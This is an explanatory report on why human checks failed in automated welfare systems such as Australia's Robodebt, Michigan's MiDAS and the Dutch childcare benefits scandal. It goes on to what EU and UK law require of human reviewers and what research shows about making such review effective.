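An agency in this position could also search for the missing parents. Larsson and Haldar found that the register already holds the necessary data for most of the groups left out. The agency could therefore list resident children for whom nobody receives the benefit and write to their parents, without first deciding who qualifies. This would still miss children who live abroad while a parent works in Norway.

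### Polish jobseekers who could not appeal

Polish job centres made a decision about each jobseeker, but nobody could appeal against a profile, and some people didn't know they had one. One jobseeker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the caseworker "just caught me off guard" with the questions. The jobseeker had never learned which profile the interview led to and had to ask the researchers what the profiles were.

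A legal right to contest their profile would not have helped people much on its own. They would also have needed to know which profile they had, what answers the caseworker had entered and how the software scored those answers. The labour ministry refused to disclose the scoring method until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. The law specified what help each profile could receive but not how the software should assign profiles, so an appeals official would have had no clear legal standard to apply.

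The ministry therefore had no appeals to show it where the profiles were wrong, only the few changes that caseworkers made.

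## Why did human checks fail to stop faulty systems?

Human checks failed for several reasons, and reviewers' excessive trust in the software was rarely the main one. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed most of the checks and had the remaining staff apply an unlawful rule. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud before anyone had looked at their cases. In the Netherlands, officials examined the childcare benefit claims that a model flagged, but they could not see why it had flagged them, and a family could lose its whole allowance over a small mistake.

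### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often told the tax office only what they had paid someone over a longer period, up to a full year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between the employer's total and the person's own reports as a likely debt. If the person agreed with the total or could not disprove it, the department recalculated the benefit by dividing the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method officials called income averaging.

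In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then quits the job and claims a benefit for the second half. The employer reports A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the student seems to have been overpaid by A$175 for each fortnight on the benefit, or A$2,275 in total. A 10% penalty brings the debt to about A$2,500, although the student actually owes nothing.

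Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay. But many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, according to an article in Austaxpolicy whose author also wrote an expert report on the method. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated the largest and most suspicious of these mismatches, about 20,000 a year. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it reflected their real income. This account comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, and is quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

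The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of that depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files it used to review in a year.

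The extra cases were also weaker. Officers had already reviewed the worst mismatches for each year, and the royal commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money owed. Going further down the list meant troubling more people who owed little or nothing, as happens when the threshold on a risk score is lowered.

### When staff applied the same rule

Robodebt was partly manual at times. In 2015, while the online system was still in development, staff ran the new process by hand. This dramatically increased the department's use of averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In early 2017, after weeks of damaging press coverage, the minister required a manual step before the department averaged anyone's income.

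The scheme then continued for more than two years. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission reports 681,292 reviews from early 2017 and notes that the scheme targeted most people after that point. Most reviews therefore seem to have taken place after the department had restored a manual step.

An officer's check could not fix the main fault. The officer could confirm the employer's total, divide it by 26 and get the same answer as the software. But in 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish that a debt existed, so even a correct calculation gave the department no lawful basis for demanding the money.

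A person could have caught some of the other faults. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's account of income that the system counted twice because it had misidentified an employer. An officer who saw two similar employers and two identical sums might well have suspected a duplicate. But the whistleblower said officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it was introducing a manual check.

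### Who noticed, and what happened next

The department had reason to doubt averaging before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. Some differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

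The department ran a pilot with 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% did not respond. The pilot suggested that averaging would be the usual result, although officials later defended it as a "last resort". Managers did not send the head of the department a written briefing on the pilot, but the royal commission thought she might have heard the results in person.

Later figures made the scheme look more accurate than it was. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides counted debts calculated by averaging as if they were real. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, so the 80% figure mostly reflected how often the department had used its own formula.

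Some frontline staff understood the problem and did not defer to the software, but they had no power to stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and a staff help desk in early 2016, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department. The royal commission found that the head failed to engage with what she wrote. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who said that staff at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one".

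Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn a debt, and several did. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal decided that income averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of what a person had earned. The department did not appeal, but it followed the tribunal's orders only in each case and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing the important ones and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

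The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, also had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had changed since. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report to defend Robodebt.

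The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department in 2015, while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

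In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, after its most senior legal adviser had advised that the method could not prove a debt and two people had sued the government in the Federal Court. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to cut costs and find fraud. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake or a lie, but only the lie is fraud. State law set the fraud penalty at 400% of the overpayment, the Associated Press (2017) reported, so someone who received US$1,000 too much would owe US$1,000 for an honest mistake and US$5,000 for fraud.

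Giest and Klievink describe how the software sent suspects an online questionnaire with answers already filled in, some of which triggered an automatic finding of fraud. Failing to reply within ten days also counted as fraud. Under Robodebt, failing to reply led to a debt calculated from averaged income. In both places, the software had no good way to distinguish someone who had moved house and never saw the message from someone with no defence.

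The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It then reviewed its findings from October 2013 onwards. The table shows the final results, taken from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

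| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The higher error rate of 93% that people often quote comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016; Associated Press, 2017). If the 40,195 cases in the table include all of these, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the others.

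A person whose case was reversed could still owe money. In most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a three-month period, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks covered by the claim. This resembles the mistake behind Robodebt, since a total for a long period is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular week.

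Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those from software alone. This is the closest thing in the three cases to a direct test of whether human review helped, but it is a weak one. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the table includes only people it accused, so it omits anyone an investigator cleared.

Suppose the software sent investigators 100 cases just like the ones it decided alone, with 85 people innocent of fraud and 15 guilty. If the investigators cleared 73 of the innocent people and accused everyone else, 12 of their 27 accusations would be wrong. Their error rate would be 44%, even though they would have saved most of the innocent people from a false accusation.

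But suppose the software sent investigators stronger cases, with 44 innocent people in every 100, and the investigators approved every accusation without opening a file. Their error rate would also be 44%, and they would have cleared nobody. The agency could show which account is closer to the truth by publishing how many flagged people its investigators cleared.

It is also unclear how much the investigators did. The agency says the software referred these cases "for further review or action", while the Associated Press (2017) says they had "some staff involvement". Nearly 10,000 findings were wrong even though the agency had assigned someone to the case. The investigators may have deferred to the software, lacked time or applied too loose a definition of fraud. The reversal rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

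Lawyers for the accused were among the first to notice that the state often could not produce evidence to support its findings. Government Technology reports that appeal judges' decisions and internal agency records also pointed to possible faults in the transfer of data from the old computer system. But only about 7% of the fraud cases in the review period were resolved through appeals, and after the layoffs that came with MiDAS, most people who phoned the agency could not get through.

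The public learned the scale of the problem only in December 2016, when the agency reviewed part of the caseload after pressure from Congressman Sander Levin. The automatic findings had stopped more than a year earlier.

Putting people back in charge of fraud findings created a different problem, a backlog of investigations. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the state auditor reviewed the agency's work from January 2020 to December 2022, which included the pandemic. At the end of that period, about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, and the agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but a long wait for an investigator can harm an honest claimant almost as much as a false accusation.

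### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had a more substantial role than officials in Australia or Michigan. Parents applied to a department of the tax authority for an allowance that covered part of their childcare costs. A model trained on correct and incorrect applications selected claims for officials to review, and the officials could ask parents for more proof before deciding what to do.

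The Dutch data protection authority found that the reasons for a score were hidden from officials. An official might therefore know that a file had been scored as risky, but not whether the problem was the parents' income, the childcare hours or something irrelevant. With nothing specific to check, the official would naturally check everything.

In the parliamentary inquiry hearings that Giest and Klievink analysed, one witness said that officials who suspected fraud from the start would search "very deeply". An official who looks long enough will probably find a mistake in most families' paperwork. The official may take that mistake as proof that the model was right, even if a family the model did not flag has made the same one.

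The recovery rules made these discoveries far more damaging. A parent who could not produce a receipt for a small amount might have to repay the entire allowance. In a hypothetical case, a family receives €10,000 in a year and cannot prove that it paid €200 of its own childcare costs. A proportionate rule might recover €200 or less, but the department could demand all €10,000. Real demands reached tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and the poorest and most indebted families suffered most.

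A better model would not have made this rule fair. Even if the model had flagged only families with real gaps in their records, and officials had confirmed every gap, the department could still have ruined people over a missing receipt.

Political pressure discouraged officials from being lenient. After a large fraud involving another benefit, ministers and senior managers made fighting fraud a priority and set performance indicators for it. Witnesses said some officials thought particular parents had made an error rather than committed fraud, but that the system's results tended to override those impressions. A former director-general told the inquiry that the systems and structures had become a "straitjacket" that prevented a real assessment of the case.

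The officials had the formal power to overrule the model, so deference seems a better explanation here than in Australia. But the testimony doesn't show how much of that deference came from trust in the model. An official who thought a parent was honest might have gone along with the flag because managers wanted results, as some Allegheny screeners did with scores they disbelieved.

### What could a careful reviewer have changed?

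To separate deference from the other failures, we can ask whether different reviewers could have prevented the harm in each case. These reviewers would have plenty of time, read every file and not trust the software, but they would still have to follow the agency's rules. If they could not have prevented the harm, deference was not the main cause.

| Arrangement | What a careful reviewer could have changed | Main failure |
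|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's online system, 2016 | Nothing in most cases, because nobody reviewed them | Missing review and an unlawful rule |
| Robodebt with staff, in 2015 and from 2017 | Some data errors, if allowed to look for them, but not the use of averaging | An unlawful rule |
| Michigan, software alone | Nothing, because nobody reviewed the finding | Missing review |
| Michigan, with an investigator | Whether the agency treated a mistake as fraud | Unclear, but possibly deference |
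| Dutch childcare allowance | The presumption of fraud, but not the harsh recovery rule | Deference together with a harsh rule |

More sceptical reviewers might therefore have prevented a good deal of harm in the Netherlands and in some of the Michigan cases. They would have made little difference to Robodebt's central fault unless they had refused to apply the rule. An officer who refused might have protected the people in their own queue, but the department could have reassigned those files.

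The table leaves out managers who ignored warnings, because that failure happened at a level above the reviewers. It mattered most in Australia, where staff, tribunal members and lawyers had each identified the same fault. *Robodebt*, by the public administration scholar Moynihan, argues that policymakers could have prevented the disaster by listening to these warnings, and recommends keeping humans in the loop so that they can warn of problems. But people had already warned of problems with Robodebt, and managers could not act on the warnings without giving up averaging, which the promised savings depended on.

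### When a mistake looks like a saving

The department running Robodebt measured the scheme's success by the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved, so a false debt of A$2,000 counted as much as a real one. An officer who spent two hours showing that someone owed nothing would have reduced both figures. Michigan's agency also gained, at least on paper, because false findings of fraud brought in penalties.

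*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six state and county systems, including MiDAS and the Allegheny screening tool, and traces how each changed over time. It classifies them by features such as where human judgement enters, how well appeals work and who bears the consequences when the software wrongly flags someone.

Michigan and Los Angeles County contrast most sharply in who pays when the software wrongly flags someone. In Michigan, that person faced a debt and a penalty. Los Angeles uses a model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so the public may pay for help that someone didn't need. Over four years, the Los Angeles system did not become more punitive, even though homelessness was a costly and politically sensitive problem. Dedyaev concludes that the most important choice is whether the state or the claimant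 pays for these errors.

The idea fits Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, where claimants had to pay first and argue afterwards, but the evidence for it is thin. One researcher chose and coded all six systems, and the Los Angeles programme differs from Michigan's in too many ways to show that the cost of errors explains their different results. A programme that cannot penalise anyone has less scope to become punitive, but it can still do harm by failing to flag someone who then becomes homeless.

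Some of what Dedyaev writes about Michigan is also misleading. The study attributes MiDAS to the pandemic but elsewhere dates the system to 2013. It also contrasts the single decision that started the fraud findings with the nine years and US$20 million settlement it took to undo them. But the agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, less than two years after they began, and most of the nine years went on lawsuits, changes to the law and compensation. Stopping the software therefore took much less time than putting right what it had done, and claimants suffered from the delay.

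### Why these cases cannot show how often checks fail

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal are well documented because they went badly wrong. If a compliance officer spots a bad formula during a trial and a manager has it fixed, there is probably no published record. Studying only disasters therefore makes human checks look less effective than they are. It can also hide other failures, because a system that underpays people may never attract enough complaints for anyone to investigate.

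The Allegheny hotline is an exception because researchers could compare the faulty scores with the correct ones and see which errors staff had caught. To estimate how often checks work, researchers would need to pick welfare systems without knowing whether they had failed, then count the faults that staff caught and those that reached claimants.

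## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

European and British law generally expects a reviewer to be competent and able to change the software's decision, but it requires little proof that reviewers improve decisions. Most duties fall on the agency, and the most detailed EU duties will not apply to benefit systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The reason to add a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects, such as refusing a benefit, or that affect someone just as seriously. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article is written as an individual right but works as a general ban. The ban does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary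 for a contract, or a law authorises it. People who need the money to live on can hardly refuse consent freely, so a welfare agency will usually need a law with safeguards for claimants.

An agency can avoid the ban by having an official make the final decision. The agency then needs no special authorisation, and Article 22 gives the claimant no right to have a person reconsider the decision. Claimants keep their ordinary rights of appeal and their other data-protection rights. A reviewer may take only a few minutes per case, so adding one can be worthwhile for the agency even if the reviewer never finds an error.

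European data-protection authorities tried to rule out token human review. Their guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers more than the software's result. An official who routinely applies a software-generated profile without influencing the outcome does not count as a reviewer.

Levitina still sees a risk of "compliance washing", in which organisations satisfy the rules on paper without protecting anyone. Breaches are also hard to detect, because an agency that considers its reviewers' involvement meaningful may decide that it needn't tell claimants about the automation. Claimants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to ask what the reviewer did with the score.

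### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA gave only a general account of its method and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one, even though SCHUFA could.

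The same reasoning could apply to a welfare score that officials nearly always follow. Polish caseworkers changed well under 1% of profiles by the ministry's early count, so a court might have treated the profile as the decision. But the judges didn't say how often officials must follow a score for this to apply, and a low override rate doesn't show whether officials checked. Also, in the case the judges heard, one organisation produced the score and another made the decision. An agency that does both can't say that somebody else made the decision, so the argument would be about how much its own official contributed.

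The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Britain left the EU, though they may take it into account.

### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since rewritten this part of it. The new rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought them into force on 5 February 2026 and left earlier decisions under the old rules.

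A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A single careless click is not enough to take a decision outside the rules, although it would be under the DWP's own definition.

The law has also become less strict about automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency can now generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person affected and lets them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene.

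Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. An agency can use such data in a solely automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data the decision relies on, or if there is a substantial public interest and a law or contract calls for the decision. Many disability benefits depend on health data, so agencies still have a reason to involve an official in those decisions.

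Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare a kind of human involvement meaningful or not meaningful. A future government could use this power to require more of reviewers, or to count a quick glance as meaningful involvement.

### What "meaningful" might mean in an office

The ICO has drafted guidance on the new test, and its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should consider the decision while there is still time to change it, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. Neither designing the software nor typing in the data counts as involvement, and typing in data was all that the Dutch form processors did after 1986.

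The guidance doesn't apply to the offices in this table, but they show how hard it could be to use.

| Reviewer | Evidence of meaningful involvement | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Polish caseworker sorting jobseekers | Could change any profile | Had about five minutes for an interview |
| Dutch childcare official | Could ask for documents and decide the claim | Could not see the reasons for a score |
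| Robodebt officer from 2017 | Handled the case before the department averaged anyone's income | Could not reject averaging |
| Swedish employment caseworker | Met the jobseeker and could make most changes alone | Could not see the score, and needed a committee's approval for some changes |

The Swedish caseworkers probably have the best claim to meaningful involvement, since they overruled the software fairly often, but their overrides made the results slightly worse on average. An agency could pass the legal test without knowing whether its reviewers correct more errors than they create.

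The draft criteria do not mention time. A well-trained reviewer with full authority could still have only three minutes for each claim. A claimant's lawyer might argue that nobody can take account of a long file in three minutes, but the agency could reply that the guidance sets no minimum time. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations already implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

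The draft requires a human to be involved in every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. A meta-level oversight team that studies a random sample of claims might find a fault that no caseworker would notice, but decisions on the other claims would still count as automated. An agency that could afford only one kind of check would therefore have a legal reason to review every case briefly, even if sampling found more errors. It could instead accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, an option the new British rules make easier.

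Some benefit software may fall outside these rules. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by people is not making a decision of its own. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Universal Credit's 55p reduction looks similar, although the ICO does count a system as making a decision if it uses profiling to decide who gets a benefit. If a court agreed with the ICO, Dana might have no right under Article 22C to human intervention over a badly coded rule, but she could still appeal.

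### Duties to inquire and to keep an open mind

British officials also have duties under administrative law, the rules courts use to control public power. These duties are older than the software and apply whether or not an agency uses it.

One legal duty is to inquire. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords considered whether a minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Another duty is not to "fetter" discretion, which means an official must not treat a policy as binding when the law gives them a choice. In 1970 the British Oxygen Company challenged a ministry that refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy, but only because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

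A caseworker who refuses Dana's advance because of a flag, without opening her file, could breach both duties. Zerilli and colleagues think that relying uncritically on an algorithm probably fetters an official's discretion, or improperly delegates it to the company that wrote the software. The delegation argument is weaker for benefits than for many other public decisions, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

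These duties are better suited to catching deference than automation bias. A claimant can use a log to show that nobody opened a file. It is much harder to prove that a reviewer read the payslips but gave them too little weight, and courts do not usually overturn a decision just because they would have weighed the evidence differently. Courts also let officials judge how much inquiry is enough, unless that judgement is irrational, so a claimant would need to show more than that the check was short.

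The duty not to fetter discretion matters only if the official has a choice, and the lower rent limit for people under 35 doesn't leave one. If Dana qualifies for an exemption and the system doesn't apply it, the decision is wrong even if the caseworker kept an open mind.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, an agency gains much less by adding a person. The Act classes AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, which means it is legal but has to meet extra requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, this is because claimants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

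Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its purpose. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so a high-risk system remains high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

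The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives several examples similar to the systems used in British and Dutch offices. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay or suspension. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk too.

A tool that only summarises medical reports is exempt because its task is narrow and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The exemption therefore depends on case handlers reading the reports, even though a summary makes it tempting not to. If they read only the summary, an omission from it could decide the claim, although the law would treat the tool as low-risk.

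The Act may not cover simpler software. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers software that "infers" how to produce its output. An introductory note to the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, and it might not have covered Poland's points system.

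The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own software has both roles. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

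Article 26 requires a welfare agency that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The agency must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since training about it helped Skitka's students only a little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer attended a course, but not that the reviewer is still alert on the 200th claim of the week. A software company also does not control the agency's caseloads or the form a reviewer must fill in to disagree. The deployer's duty to provide "support" might cover these if courts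 read it to include enough time.

Agencies don't have to meet these duties for benefit systems until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, National Law Review reports.

Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in service by the December 2027 date comply with Articles 14 and 26, unless they significantly change the design after that date. This gives agencies a reason to put nearly finished systems into service before the cutoff. A benefit model introduced in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without meeting the two articles, while one introduced a month later might have to meet them immediately.

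### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws like these can make matters worse. Green collected 41 documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-scoring tools.

| Approach to human oversight | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | An agency can comply by adding a token reviewer |
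| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Require meaningful human input | 7 | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

These numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents in the second row are about the Allegheny screening tool or risk scores in American criminal justice, which Green chose because they were controversial.

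Green argues that human review gives little protection, because most evidence suggests people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that a promise of review still reassures politicians and the public, which helps agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

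One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. There is no point in having a score that can't change any sentence, and if the score can change one, the judge's discretion has not removed the worries about its accuracy and fairness.

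Agencies can also describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

Evidence from welfare and child protection only partly supports the first step. The Swedish results fit it, but Green acknowledges that Allegheny staff caught many errors, and combining a score with human judgement also had benefits in the later Colorado trial. Much of Green's evidence comes from judges, police officers and laboratory experiments, so it may not apply equally to people who check benefit claims.

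The second step doesn't depend entirely on the first. Even if reviewers catch some errors, an agency can point to them as reassurance without measuring how many they catch. The DWP defends its advances model this way without saying how often caseworkers clear the people the model flags. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that both the algorithm and the review work before using either.

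### Who takes the blame?

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from leaders and software companies to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the investigation. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, also blamed the investigation, calling it "sloppy", and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

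The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Blame and legal responsibility can fall on different people. Data-protection law holds the agency responsible for its decisions, and the AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. In the best-known welfare failures, much of the blame eventually went to people at the top. The Robodebt inquiries concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal. But this took years in both cases, and thousands of families were harmed in the meantime. An ordinary mistake gets no public inquiry, and a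 manager can easily trace it to the caseworker who approved it.

Holding reviewers responsible for errors can be fair and useful, since it can give them a reason to check. But when an agency blames them for errors they lacked the time, information or power to correct, they may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. They can easily defend following the software by saying that the score was high.

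One reply to both Green and Elish is that a formal duty gives claimants something to enforce. Because of the legal test, campaigners who complained that DWP caseworkers played no meaningful part in some payment suspensions were describing a possible breach of the law, not just poor office practice. Courts can also order changes that an agency has resisted, as in the South African ruling on grant appeals. Without any duty to involve a person, an agency might keep the same poor algorithm and dismiss the reviewers. Green doesn't want that either, so the disagreement is mainly about how much protection a reviewer can provide.

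The right is less useful if claimants can't find out how the decision was made. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a human took part in a decision, which would help if the record contained more than a ticked box. Even a successful challenge may only lead to another review, by an equally hurried official with the same data.

The duty might also help reviewers. If a manager told a British officer not to check results, as the whistleblower said happened under Robodebt, the officer could reply by email that skipping the check might make the decision solely automated in law. The manager might ignore the email, as Colleen Taylor's superiors ignored her warnings, but a regulator or a claimant's lawyer could later use it as evidence.

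## What makes human review effective?

Researchers have tested few of the measures that experts recommend for improving human review, and hardly any in a benefit office. The measure they have studied most is asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer, but even those experiments have produced conflicting results.

Two guides from September 2025 collect many of the recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) to advise American benefit agencies on behalf of two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They acknowledge that research does not yet show which techniques suit benefits work.

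### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may look only for reasons to accept it. Requiring reviewers to record their own answer before they see the recommendation makes them open the file, which helps prevent lapses of attention. It also stops them from skipping the check to save time, though the agency then has to pay for that time.

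*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a simulated welfare office in which four language models reviewed eligibility decisions. Across 16,070 decisions, the models corrected fewer of the software's errors in routine cases when they saw its recommendation before making a provisional assessment. The share they corrected fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. When the recommendation came first, more accurate software also made the models depend on it more in unusual cases.

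The simulation used formulas to track attention and trust, so its results on both depend on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test on people, not as estimates of human behaviour.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from a supposed AI, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case. About half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating.

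The people who judged first then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change their answer. After seeing it, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group when they could see the rating, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first had therefore given up a correct answer. Ten of the 74 accepted the AI's rating, while 32 settled on "medium". In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups did almost equally well once they had seen the wrong advice.

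In this research, judging before seeing the advice protected people's first judgement from wrong advice, but did not clearly improve the decision they made after seeing it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite the research as evidence that judging first reduces the influence of wrong advice.

Other experiments found more benefit from having people judge before they see the software's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for a meal, in which people who answered first did better when the AI was wrong and followed it less often. In a 2019 experiment on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Judging first also helped people under time pressure in the experiment with alien patients. None of the participants in these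 experiments were caseworkers checking benefit claims.

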